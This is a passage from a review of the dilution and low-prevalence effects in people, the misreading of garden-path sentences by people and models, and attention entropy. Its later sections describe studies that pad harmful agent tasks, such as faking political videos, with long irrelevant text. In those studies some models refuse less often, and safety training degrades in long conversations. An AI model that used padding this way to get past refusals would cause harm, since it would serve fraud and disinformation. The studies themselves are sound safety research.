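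Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, tried to keep the experimenter from seeming to be the source of the evidence. They gave 185 people a summary of a real assault case from Paris and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty, before and after presenting further evidence. The relevant evidence was that he had threatened the victim several times, and the irrelevant evidence was that he took long strides and wore bright clothes. In one version witnesses supplied all the further evidence, and in the other it had no named source.

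| | Change in belief after the threats alone | Change after threats, strides and clothes |
|---|---|---|
| No named source | +9.3 points | +4.8 points |
| Witnesses | +7.4 points | −1.4 points |

Dilution still occurred, which counts against the conversational explanation, though not decisively. Participants could still assume that the researchers had left the bright clothes in the summary for a reason. The witness who described the clothes was also unreliable, which may have made participants doubt the whole case.

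In a second study, with 100 people, Madsen and colleagues swapped the witnesses' roles. Dilution appeared when the unreliable witness supplied the irrelevant facts but not when the reliable one did. But when the reliable witness supplied the irrelevant facts, the unreliable one reported the threats, and belief in the defendant's guilt fell below its starting point, leaving little to dilute.

Conversational norms probably contribute to the effect with verbal descriptions, but Tetlock and Boettger's students diluted their judgements even after being told that the information might or might not be useful. Such norms also seem unlikely to explain the result with white pixels.

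Two other accounts question whether averaging causes the effect. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that irrelevant facts change how well a person fits a category. For example, a lazy student who keeps plants no longer matches the usual picture of a lazy student. Irrelevant facts that fit the picture can remove or reverse the effect. If this also applies to documents, the kind of harmless text around a request would matter as well as the amount.

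In *A dilution effect without dilution*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020) found the dilution effect in five experiments, but concluded that people combined the two pieces of evidence accurately and misjudged cases where one piece was missing. If so, the judgement that most researchers treat as the undiluted baseline is the faulty one.

### Missing what rarely appears

Looking through forty pages for anything harmful is more like searching a suitcase than forming an impression of a person. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched displays for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of them.

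| Displays containing a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. It also seems to occur in professional work. When researchers added mammograms with known cancers to a clinic's normal reading, trained readers missed 30% of them.

These experiments vary prevalence, which is how often a target appears across many displays, rather than dilution, which is how much harmless material surrounds a target within one display. A content moderator checking uploads would face both low prevalence and dilution, since few uploads contain anything dangerous and the dangerous part may be a single line. But the experiments described here used letters, luggage and medical scans. None asked people to find a harmful sentence in a long text, so applying their results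 to moderators is an extrapolation.

Searchers can miss rare targets because they need more evidence before reporting one or because they give up sooner. One eye-tracking study found that when targets were rare, people made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target. A language model has no direct equivalent to a reader who stops before reaching a harmful request, because it processes every token it receives.

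Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets were rare, usually appearing in 2% to 5% of displays, with one where they appeared in about half. The threshold rose by 1.80 standard deviations when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The estimated drop in sensitivity was only 0.13 (interval −0.11 to 0.37), so sensitivity may not have changed. Professionals shifted about as much as novices.

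The direction of the threshold shift is fairly well established, but its size is uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because weaker results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could also obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

Separating a change in threshold from a change in sensitivity is also harder than these figures suggest. If a searcher's misses rise from 7% to 30% while sensitivity stays the same, a false alarm rate that started at 3% must fall to about 0.2%, or two mistakes in a thousand displays with no target. A few accidental key presses would hide that drop.

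Feedback makes the shift larger. In studies where people learned after every display whether they had been right, the threshold moved almost one standard deviation more than in studies without feedback. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Levari and colleagues found the opposite shift when people sorted items one at a time into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people expanded it to include items they would earlier have left out. A moderator who never learns which decisions were right might therefore drift towards flagging too much.

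### What helps people find rare targets

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect persisted when researchers tried to reduce it by making people wait before answering, filming them, or using an eye tracker to show them which parts of a display they had not yet looked at.

The low-prevalence effect did disappear when Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. This fits the idea that people still have the evidence and mainly become reluctant to act on it. The method is no use for airport screening, because screeners would have to pick an item out of every bag. When another team added a second step, asking people to decide whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect came back.

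Becker and colleagues tested whether adding extra targets helps people find rare ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among 12 letters, most of them slightly misshapen Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the 250 test displays. The researchers then added 50 displays with feedback. These either came in one block, with a T in half of them, or were scattered through the session, with a T in all of them. Both versions helped students find more of the Ts in the test displays, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took longer to decide that no T was there, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

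In a later experiment with eye tracking, planted targets drew people's eyes towards items that looked like the planted ones. They did not change how many items people inspected or how much evidence they needed, which suggests that the extra time does not reflect a more thorough search. When students searched for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. By the same logic, planting poisoning requests in a moderator's queue might do little to help the moderator detect fraud. The last experiment suggested that planting works by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback itself.

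Airports already do something similar. In many countries, scanners add fake weapons to the images of passengers' bags, then show the screener a message saying that the weapon was a test. Authorities use this mainly to train staff and monitor their performance.

A second reader can also help, though Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. In an earlier study by Kunar and colleagues, pairs who read a mammogram in the same room became more sensitive, while pairs who read it separately shifted their thresholds less. A computer can replace the second reader by marking suspicious areas, but people tend to rely on the marks and miss more cancers when the marks are wrong or absent.

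Kunar tested whether the timing of the marks mattered. The volunteers had no medical training, and 10% of the mammograms contained a cancer. Volunteers missed fewer cancers when they searched each image before the marks appeared, and they raised no more false alarms. When they could choose whether to see the marks, they asked for them on only 34% of trials.

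## The same hard sentences given to people and to language models

Researchers can give a person and a language model the same difficult sentence and ask both the same question about it. If both go wrong in the same places, experiments on human misreading become a better guide to how models fail. Using single sentences also limits the effect of length and dilution on the result.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) compares people with 31 models on seven kinds of sentence. Four kinds are garden-path sentences, like the one about the man and the deer. *Double center-embedded* sentences nest one clause inside a second, and the second inside a third. *Depth-charge* sentences combine several negations. Most readers think "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" means that no head injury should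 be ignored, but its literal meaning is that any head injury can be ignored, however trivial. *Interference* sentences contain two similar nouns, such as "banker" and "barber", which readers confuse.

Each hard sentence has an easy version. For example, readers of "The chef hired last month worked overtime" may at first think the chef hired somebody. The easy version begins "The chef which was hired", which avoids this misreading. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the garden-path sentences in the first four rows. Users can't turn off reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5, so the researchers ran it at low and high reasoning effort.

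| Hard sentence | Question | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort | GPT-5 on easy partner, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | 13.3 | 32 | 87 | 27 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? | 18.5 | 45 | 81 | 80 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | 29.7 | 45 | 92 | 53 |
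| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? | 41.7 | 65 | 94 | 98 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? | 28.0 | 83 | 82 | 94 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | 32.3 | 98 | 98 | 95 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? | 36.9 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

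On average, people answered 25.8% of the garden-path questions correctly, and GPT-5 at low effort answered 46.8% correctly. On the interference sentences, people scored 36.9% and GPT-5 scored 100%. GPT-5 had almost no trouble with two kinds of sentence that most people misunderstand, but it got more than half of the garden-path questions wrong.

High reasoning effort raised GPT-5's garden-path average by about 42 points, to roughly 88%, and barely changed its other scores. Reasoning lowered the weakest models' scores across the seven types, by about 26 points for Qwen-0.6B, one of the smallest, and about 18 for DeepSeek-1.5B. It often lowered garden-path scores even in models that gained overall.

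The types that were hard for people also tended to be hard for larger models. The closest match was OpenAI's o4-mini, whose difficulty ranking for the seven types had a correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. The performance gap between hard and easy sentences appeared mostly in models of medium strength, because very weak models did badly on both versions and very strong ones did well on both.

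### Reading conditions and a doubtful answer key

People and models read these sentences under different conditions. People saw one word at a time, each for 400 milliseconds, and could not look back. They then had five seconds to answer, and the researchers counted a late answer as wrong. Each person saw only one test sentence, so nobody could learn the pattern or get tired. The models received the whole sentence and the question together, after a few solved examples of other kinds.

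A person might therefore fail because they forgot a word or ran out of time, while the model still had every word available. People who could reread the sentence would probably do better. Comparing scores on the hard and easy versions within each group is safer than comparing people's scores with GPT-5's.

A bigger problem is that the researchers followed earlier experiments in counting "no" as the right answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?", when the accurate answer is "not necessarily". People who understand the grammar can therefore be marked wrong for reasonably guessing "yes".

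The easy version of the deer sentence, "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", has no garden path, yet people scored only 19.1% on it, against 13.3% on the hard version. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the easy version than on the hard one, so its 32% on the deer sentences is poor evidence that the grammar misled it. The question about the lights has a similar weakness, since a policeman who sees that the lights are off has arguably seen the lights.

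Averaged over the four garden-path types, GPT-5 scored 64.5% on the easy partners. The misleading grammar therefore lowered its score by about 18 points, which is only part of the 53 points by which it fell short of a perfect score on the garden-path sentences. Most of the drop came from the chef and the complex houses types, where GPT-5 scored 33 and 35 points lower.

### Three causes of garden-path errors

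An earlier study by the same team separates the grammar from the guesswork. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, tested three possible reasons why people say that the man hunted the deer:

- The word order leads readers to a wrong analysis, which they fail to undo completely.
- Deer are a plausible thing to hunt, so readers connect the two wherever the words stand.
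- "Hunted" leaves readers looking for something that the man hunted, while "washed" can be complete without an object, because a boy can wash himself.

To test these, the researchers moved the clauses around, replaced the deer with a child, and used verbs such as "washed". People correctly answered 95.4% of questions about the basic events, such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", but only 37.0% of questions about the tempting misreading.

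All three causes mattered, and plausibility mattered more than word order. With verbs like "hunted" and a plausible noun, the effect of word order narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). The effect was much clearer with verbs like "washed", where the answer key is sound. "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" means that the boy washed himself, so "no" really is the right answer.

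The same changes affected many of the models in the same direction. The six conditions had much the same order of difficulty for every model family as for people. Larger models also matched people more closely in which individual sentences were hard. The best model, o1-preview, averaged 78%.

Two further tests don't depend on the yes-or-no answer key. In the first, Amouyal and colleagues asked models to split each sentence into two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly all the models got more than 90% of the rearranged sentences right, but every model did worse on the garden-path versions. They did better when the wrong reading was implausible, as with a man hunting a child. In the second, the image generator DALL-E 3 drew a boy washing a dog for the garden-path sentence, but drew the scene correctly for the rearranged one.

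These results are better evidence of misreading than the yes-or-no scores are, because a model that only guessed what the man was probably hunting should have made the same mistake in both word orders.

### Moses questions for models

Early tests of the Moses illusion in models gave mixed results and are now mainly of historical interest. Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, gave models trivia questions that contained a wrong word, such as "cat" in a question about Snoopy, and told them to say "wrong" if they noticed an error. The January 2023 version of ChatGPT flagged 13% of questions when the wrong word was closely related to the right one, and 17% when it was more distant, such as "mouse". Vicuna, a smaller open model, flagged about 2% of each.

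ChatGPT detected distant words slightly better, which resembles the human pattern, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers excluded examples published in the original research. More importantly, ChatGPT rarely flagged any problem. It also raised no false alarms on the valid questions, so a high threshold for flagging problems could explain part of the result.

For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 50 new trick questions, including one about where whales have their gills. Of the people they tested, 64% fell for the trick. On these questions and a set of maths puzzles, GPT-3 made human-like errors, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them.

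*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts a model's error as a semantic illusion only if the same model, without further training, can answer an equivalent question correctly. This excludes errors caused by ignorance, which experiments on people usually exclude too.

Later studies test related errors. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) uses questions that assume something false, as the Moses question does, and tests how wording and the likelihood of the scenario affect whether a model accepts the assumption. *When Context Misleads* (2026) looks at words such as "again", which make sense only if something has happened before. People can overlook that it hasn't. The study found signs of the same illusion in ten models exposed to Dutch, and related words elsewhere in the text interfered when the story was incoherent. This is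 closer to the Moses illusion than to dilution, because the interference comes from related words.

### Fetching earlier words by their features

The theory of *cue-based retrieval* connects these errors in people to attention in models. According to this theory, people can keep only a few items in mind as they read, so they must often retrieve an earlier word from memory. The current word supplies cues, and the reader retrieves whatever matches them best. A plural verb, for example, prompts the reader to look for a noun that is both a subject and plural.

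A second word that matches some of the cues can get in the way, which psychologists call *similarity-based interference*. Timkey and Linzen (2023), in *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference*, give the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". "Key" is the subject but "cabinets" is plural, so each matches one cue. Readers who mistakenly retrieve "cabinets" don't notice the grammatical error, and on average people read "are" faster here than after "The key to the cabinet". Meaning can interfere too. People find "The drawer with the knife cut the bread" more acceptable than the same sentence with "handle" in place of "knife", since knives cut bread.

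Interference slows people down when they read a grammatical sentence. In an experiment by Van Dyke, people took longer to read "was complaining" when the sentence contained two nouns that were each a subject, because both were candidates for who was complaining.

Attention works in a similar way. A token's query vector plays the part of the cues, the key vectors play the part of the features, and a better match gives a higher score. In *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (2021), Ryu and Lewis proposed measuring interference by how widely a head spreads its attention. The measure is called *attention entropy*:

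H = −Σⱼ αⱼ log₂ αⱼ

The weights αⱼ are the shares of attention that go to each earlier word. Entropy is zero if one word gets all the attention, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ n, if n words share the attention equally. Oh and Schuler later divided the entropy by that maximum to make texts of different lengths easier to compare.

Suppose a verb's attention is split among its subject, another noun and two other words. In these invented figures, the other noun resembles the subject in one case and not in the other.

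| | Subject | Other noun | Each remaining word | Entropy | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns differ | 85% | 5% | 5% | 0.85 | 42% |
| Nouns are similar | 45% | 45% | 5% | 1.47 | 73% |

One similar word has nearly halved the subject's share of attention. By the softmax formula, a distractor with the same score as the target takes as much attention as about 20 filler words that each score 3 points lower, so one similar word can have the same effect as dilution by many filler words. The two can't be distinguished by entropy alone, because attention spread thinly over thousands of filler words also has high entropy.

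### Testing attention entropy on readers

If attention entropy measures interference in people, readers should slow down where it is high. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues tested this in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval* (2025), using the reading times of 180 people who read stories one word at a time at their own pace. They controlled for word length, frequency and predictability.

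Reading times averaged 335 milliseconds, and they were 1.8 milliseconds longer when an ordinary language model's normalised entropy was one standard deviation higher. The difference was about 2.9 milliseconds for a model whose attention works on whole phrases, using the sentence's grammatical structure. Each measure explained some variation that the other did not. The phrase-based measure also predicted reading times independently of distance, so its effect wasn't just due to older material being harder to retrieve.

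The effects are small but fairly consistent. They concern reading speed, and a slow reader may still understand the sentence. Entropy also doesn't fully capture reading difficulty. *Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty* (2026) reports that energy, another quantity inside a model, predicted reading times even after accounting for attention entropy.

Timkey and Linzen objected that ordinary models have far too much memory access to resemble people. The smallest version of GPT-2, the model in Ryu and Lewis's study, has 144 attention heads, which amounts to 144 retrievals per word. Timkey and Linzen built a model with a single head, which makes one retrieval per word, and trained it mainly to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles.

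The single head learned to find the subjects of verbs well above chance. It also gave less attention to the true subject when another noun matched the verb in number or in meaning, and the two effects were additive, as they are in people. It matched the size of the human effects less well. When no noun interfered, people correctly ruled out the verb 75% to 90% of the time, while the model gave the subject only 53% to 56% of the attention that went to the two nouns. In the model, meaning also interfered less than number did, a difference that did not appear in the human data.

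GPT-2 showed a similar pattern of interference in the probabilities it assigned to the verbs, even though it has 144 attention heads. A tight limit on retrieval can therefore produce human-like interference, but isn't necessary for it.

### Whether limited memory explains the errors

Amouyal and colleagues suggest that memory explains why GPT-5 does much better on some sentences than on others. They argue that nested clauses and similar nouns strain human working memory, and that models have more working memory than people do. A garden-path sentence instead requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation, and extra memory doesn't help with that. They present this explanation as a conjecture and call for experiments to test it.

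Having every word available only partly explains the good scores, and a model also has to have learned how to use those words. Small models have the whole sentence available too, but Gemma-4B, for example, scored only 35% on the interference sentences and 42% on their easy partners.

Plausibility may explain the pattern about as well as memory does. The tempting but wrong reading of a garden-path or depth-charge sentence is usually plausible. In the interference example, a barber is no more likely than a banker to climb a mountain, so general knowledge doesn't favour the wrong answer. GPT-4o scored 98% on interference sentences but 32% on depth-charge sentences, compared with 78% on the easy counterparts of the depth-charge sentences. The 2025 results can't distinguish between the two explanations because the seven sentence types differ in too many ways.

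Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tried to strain a model's memory directly. They placed pieces of arithmetic between the words of sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", then asked whether the bartender had blended the cocktail. In one condition the model also had to solve the sums, and in another it could ignore them. Both conditions used the same text, so any difference between them should come from the extra task.

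GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made more errors on implausible sentences when they had to solve the sums, though o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% correct overall. The models were most likely to make mistakes when the main words, read in order without the grammar, suggested a sensible event. GPT-4.1 and three other models did worse on implausible sentences whenever the sums were present, even when they were supposed to ignore them, and having to solve the sums caused no clear further drop in accuracy.

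People showed a similar shift. The gap between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 points without sums, 3.5 points when people ignored the sums and 6.4 points when they solved them. Only 14 people remained after the researchers excluded those who did poorly, too few for a statistical test.

Emura and Sugawara interpret the results as a sign that models have something like limited working memory. The extra task may compete with the sentence for some shared capacity, but the experiment doesn't identify that capacity or explain why GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behave differently. Length alone is unlikely to explain the results, because in an earlier study by Asami and Sugawara, longer sentences lowered accuracy on plausible and implausible sentences alike, without making models rely more on plausibility.

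Strong models, then, misread sentences as people do mainly when a wrong interpretation makes sense. Their errors are least like people's on the sentences that most clearly overload human memory, so a human-sized memory limit is unlikely to be the main cause. A second task can make some models more likely to accept a sensible but wrong interpretation, and the chatbot with the residents' minutes has a second task, because the user told it to answer every question in them. But the line on page 27 has no sensible innocent interpretation, and none of these experiments used a harmful request.

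## Agents given up to 200,000 tokens of padding

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, such as a web search or an email account. Its input grows long because search results and earlier steps stay in the text it processes. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of other text, about ten times the length of the residents' minutes, and measured how often four models refused.

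The tasks came from AgentHarm, a public test with 44 basic tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation. A typical task asks the agent to make a fake video of two politicians and post it as real. The tools are simulated, so the agent never posts anything. The researchers used the easiest wording, which names the first tool to call and spells out the steps, so that failures would come from the padding and not from the task's difficulty. A rubric scored how much of each task the agent completed, and another language model judged whether it had refused.

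They tried four kinds of padding, placed either before or after the task:

- random tokens
- fiction unrelated to the task
- encyclopedia and textbook passages on the task's general subject, such as propaganda
- other AgentHarm tasks, with an instruction to ignore them

The other AgentHarm tasks are not pure distractor text, because some of them are harmful too.

### Refusals moved in opposite directions

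The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Advertised input limit | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million tokens | rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | fell from about 80% to 10% or 40% | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit | fell by 10 points |
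| GPT-5 | 400,000 | stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested beyond |

Grok 4 Fast has two figures because the paper is inconsistent. Its refusal rate fell to about 10% according to the abstract, but halved according to the results section, which would leave it at about 40%. Either way, Grok 4 Fast refused much less often with padding, while GPT-4.1-nano refused much more often. Grok 4 Fast's ability to do the tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, at most 5% of its advertised context limit.

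Padding did less damage when it came before the task. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that this keeps the instructions close to the point where the model starts to act on them. GPT-4.1-nano completed harmful tasks most often when the padding was fiction, followed by text on the same subject as the task, random tokens, and other tasks. Grok 4 Fast showed no such pattern.

All four models date from 2025. The test has only 44 tasks, so each one accounts for more than two percentage points, although the researchers ran each task at least three times.

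### Refusing, failing and stopping halfway

GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original level. Its extra refusals look like an improvement in safety, but they account for only part of that drop. The share of tasks it did not refuse fell from 95% to about 60%. If it had done those tasks as well as before, it would have kept about 63% of its score. For the score to fall to a third, its performance on those tasks must have dropped by nearly half, about as much as on harmless tasks. This estimate is rough because an agent that refuses midway still earns credit for the steps it completed.

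Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the new refusals. A model that has lost track of its instructions may reply that it can't help, and a judge could count that as a refusal. Comparing refusals of harmful and harmless tasks at each length would show whether the model had simply become more likely to refuse any task.

Falling refusals are just as hard to interpret, because a model that produces nonsense doesn't refuse either. At 200,000 tokens Grok 4 Fast completed none of the harmless tasks, so it was unlikely to complete a harmful task that it failed to refuse. The drop in refusals between 5,000 and 50,000 tokens is more worrying, because the model could still complete tasks. Even so, its scores on harmful tasks in that range stayed close to their level without padding.

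DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the clearest sign of doing more harm because of padding. With up to 50,000 tokens of it, the model refused slightly less often and completed more of the harmful tasks, while its performance on harmless tasks stayed fairly stable. Even in this case, the refusal count doesn't show whether the model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and continued anyway.

The choice of judge also affects the refusal count. GPT-5 often declined by proposing a harmless alternative, and the small model that judged the other agents did not recognize these answers as refusals. The researchers switched to a larger judge for GPT-5 and told it to count them.

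An agent can also refuse after it has used at least one tool, which Hadeliya and colleagues call a *delayed* refusal. For example, it might search for material for a smear campaign and then decline to post the result. This counts the same in a refusal rate as declining at the outset, although the agent may already have done part of the harm.

Only a small percentage of refusals were delayed, but their share grew with the padding, especially for Grok 4 Fast. Hadeliya and colleagues think long inputs may weaken a model's early detection of harm, so that it reacts only after starting the work. Alternatively, the agent's own tool calls may repeat the harmful aim near the end of the text, where padding no longer separates it from the next decision. The share could also rise without any increase in delayed refusals. If immediate refusals fell from 30 to 12 while delayed ones stayed at 3, the delayed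 share would rise from 9% to 20%.

### Distraction in ordinary tasks

Padding also lowers performance on tasks unrelated to safety, so the lost refusals could come from general distraction. Gao, Chen and Huang measured which kinds of text distract models most in *The First Drop of Ink* (2026). They gave models questions whose answer was in one passage and surrounded that passage with others until the input reached a set length. Some of the added passages were *hard distractors*, Wikipedia passages on the same topic that did not contain the answer. The rest consisted of repeated filler such as "The grass is green."

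The table gives the percentage of correct answers at 128,000 tokens on one of their four sets of questions.

| Hard distractors, as a share of the surrounding passages | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.0 | 68.0 | 91.5 |
| 10% | 72.5 | 45.5 | 84.5 |
| 100% | 62.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 |

The first tenth of the hard distractors caused between 50% and 63% of the loss, compared with the 10% it would have caused if every hard distractor did equal damage.

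The attention formula predicts this kind of curve. Gao and colleagues examined the few attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that pick out relevant passages. In these heads, the answer passage scored about 7 to 10 points above the filler but only 2 to 3 points above the hard distractors. On average, a hard-distractor token received about 340 times as much attention as a filler token.

Suppose the answer passage has 125 tokens and the other passages have 128,000, or 1,024 times as many. With gaps of 8.5 and 2.5 points, and p as the hard distractors' share of the other passages, the answer passage receives

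A = 1 / (1 + 1,024 · [(1 − p)·e⁻⁸·⁵ + p·e⁻²·⁵])

In this idealised calculation, the right passage gets 83% of the attention with no hard distractors, 49% when they make up 1% of the other passages, 10% when they make up 10%, and 1% when they make up all of them. Once a few hard distractors receive most of the attention, adding more can reduce the right passage's share only a little further. Accuracy fell much less steeply than this idealised share, so a model can still answer many questions when the right passage gets little attention.

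The residents' minutes are closer to a version of the test that used random Wikipedia passages as filler, with no hard distractors. The effect of this unrelated text varied widely between models. When the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 44.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 88.5% to 82.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.0% to 91.5% for the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B.

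Gao and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first, sharpening the attention weights so that high-scoring tokens gained a larger share, made Llama-3.1-8B less accurate at every mix of passages. They think this happened because the model had learned to work with the original weights. The second, deleting hard distractors, helped about as much as deleting random passages, which suggests that most of the benefit came from shortening the text. Deleting hard distractors clearly helped more only when almost none of them remained.

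The AgentHarm results only partly support the idea that similar text distracts most. Padding made of other tasks did the most damage for GPT-4.1-nano, which fits the idea, but text on the same subject did less damage than random tokens. Similar form may therefore matter more than similar topic. If so, the other questions in the residents' minutes could distract the model from the one about poison, even though they concern drains and parking.

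### Stable averages that hide changed answers

Padding may have changed which tasks GPT-5 refuses even though its refusal rate stayed steady, because new refusals could offset the tasks it no longer refuses. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found changes of this kind on ordinary questions.

The researchers tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four sets, placing 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before each question. Every model answered each question 20 times without padding and 20 times with it, twice with each of ten different paddings. This let the researchers measure how much padding changed the chance of a correct answer on each question.

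A model's answers to the same question vary by chance, so picking out the questions with the biggest drops exaggerates the damage from padding. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated how large each measure would be if padding had no effect, and subtracted that estimate. The table gives the adjusted figures for MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Accuracy is a percentage, and all other figures are in percentage points.

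| Model and test | Accuracy without padding | Change in average accuracy | Average size of change per question, up or down | Average drop in the worst-hit tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Mistral-Large-3 lost 3 points on average on the science test, but it lost 53 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. Gains on other questions offset most of those losses. On MMLU-Pro, one model's score changes were, on average, uncorrelated with another's, so testing one model would not show which questions another would get wrong. Scores tended to change more on questions where a model was already unsure, but they could rise or fall.

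Even ten tokens of padding changed some answers, and longer padding generally changed more. Zhang and colleagues also tried realistic padding, such as random web pages and earlier questions and answers from the same test. The questions and answers caused the largest average changes, which again suggests that text in the same form as the task distracts more.

Reasoning before answering reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its drop in the worst-hit tenth of MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. With GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, arithmetic errors mostly disappeared, but the model still sometimes solved the wrong problem.

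None of these questions was harmful, and nobody has shown that refusals change in the same way. If they do, refusing one more fraud task does not make up for completing a different one, so a padding study should report how often the agent refuses each task as well as the overall refusal rate. Hadeliya and colleagues break their results down by category of harm but not by task.

Training can make models less distractible. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a model before its assistant training, found that adding irrelevant documents lowered scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%. After the developers trained the model on questions surrounded by irrelevant text, the drop was 10%. But later training can have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues found that the assistant version of Google's Gemma-4-12B lost 40.7 points on its worst-hit questions, compared with 24.5 for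 the base model. Developers therefore can't assume that training a model to refuse also makes it resistant to padding.

General distraction probably explains most of the agents' loss of skill. It explains the refusals less well, because they rose in one model and fell in another. Grok 4 Fast's refusals also began to fall after 5,000 tokens, long before its performance on harmless tasks collapsed. Recognising a harmful task requires different abilities from completing it, so padding could impair one before the other.

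### When the harmful aim is not stated

A model might also miss harm in a long text because it has to infer the harmful aim. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found that 15 models nearly always refused when a harmful aim was stated, but refused far less often when they had to infer it, even with no filler. With no filler to dilute the aim, the difference must come from the need to infer it. If a test both hides the aim and adds filler, researchers could mistake a failure of inference for dilution.

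### Long conversations in ordinary use

Evidence from everyday use comes mainly from OpenAI. Its August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, followed reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The company wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its rules.

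OpenAI gave no failure rate and did not identify the cause. Still, its statement is good evidence that the problem occurs outside experiments, because the company can examine far more real conversations than outside researchers can and had little reason to exaggerate the fault. The statement is weaker evidence for dilution, because a conversation about someone's distress is not distractor text. Earlier messages can change what a later request means, and the model's own replies may influence its next answer.

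Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The updated GPT-5 was safer than before, and its safety held up better as conversations got longer.

Part of that gain may have had little to do with length. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for a separate set of difficult prompts, without sorting them by length. The share of acceptable answers about self-harm instructions rose from 80.5% to 89.0% with the same update.

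By May 2026 OpenAI was working on warning signs that build up over time. Its post *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. The post gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

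OpenAI added "safety summaries" to address risks that span several conversations. A separate model writes these short notes on earlier warning signs for ChatGPT to use later. Reducing a long history to a few relevant lines should help against dilution, provided the model writing the summary detects the warning signs.

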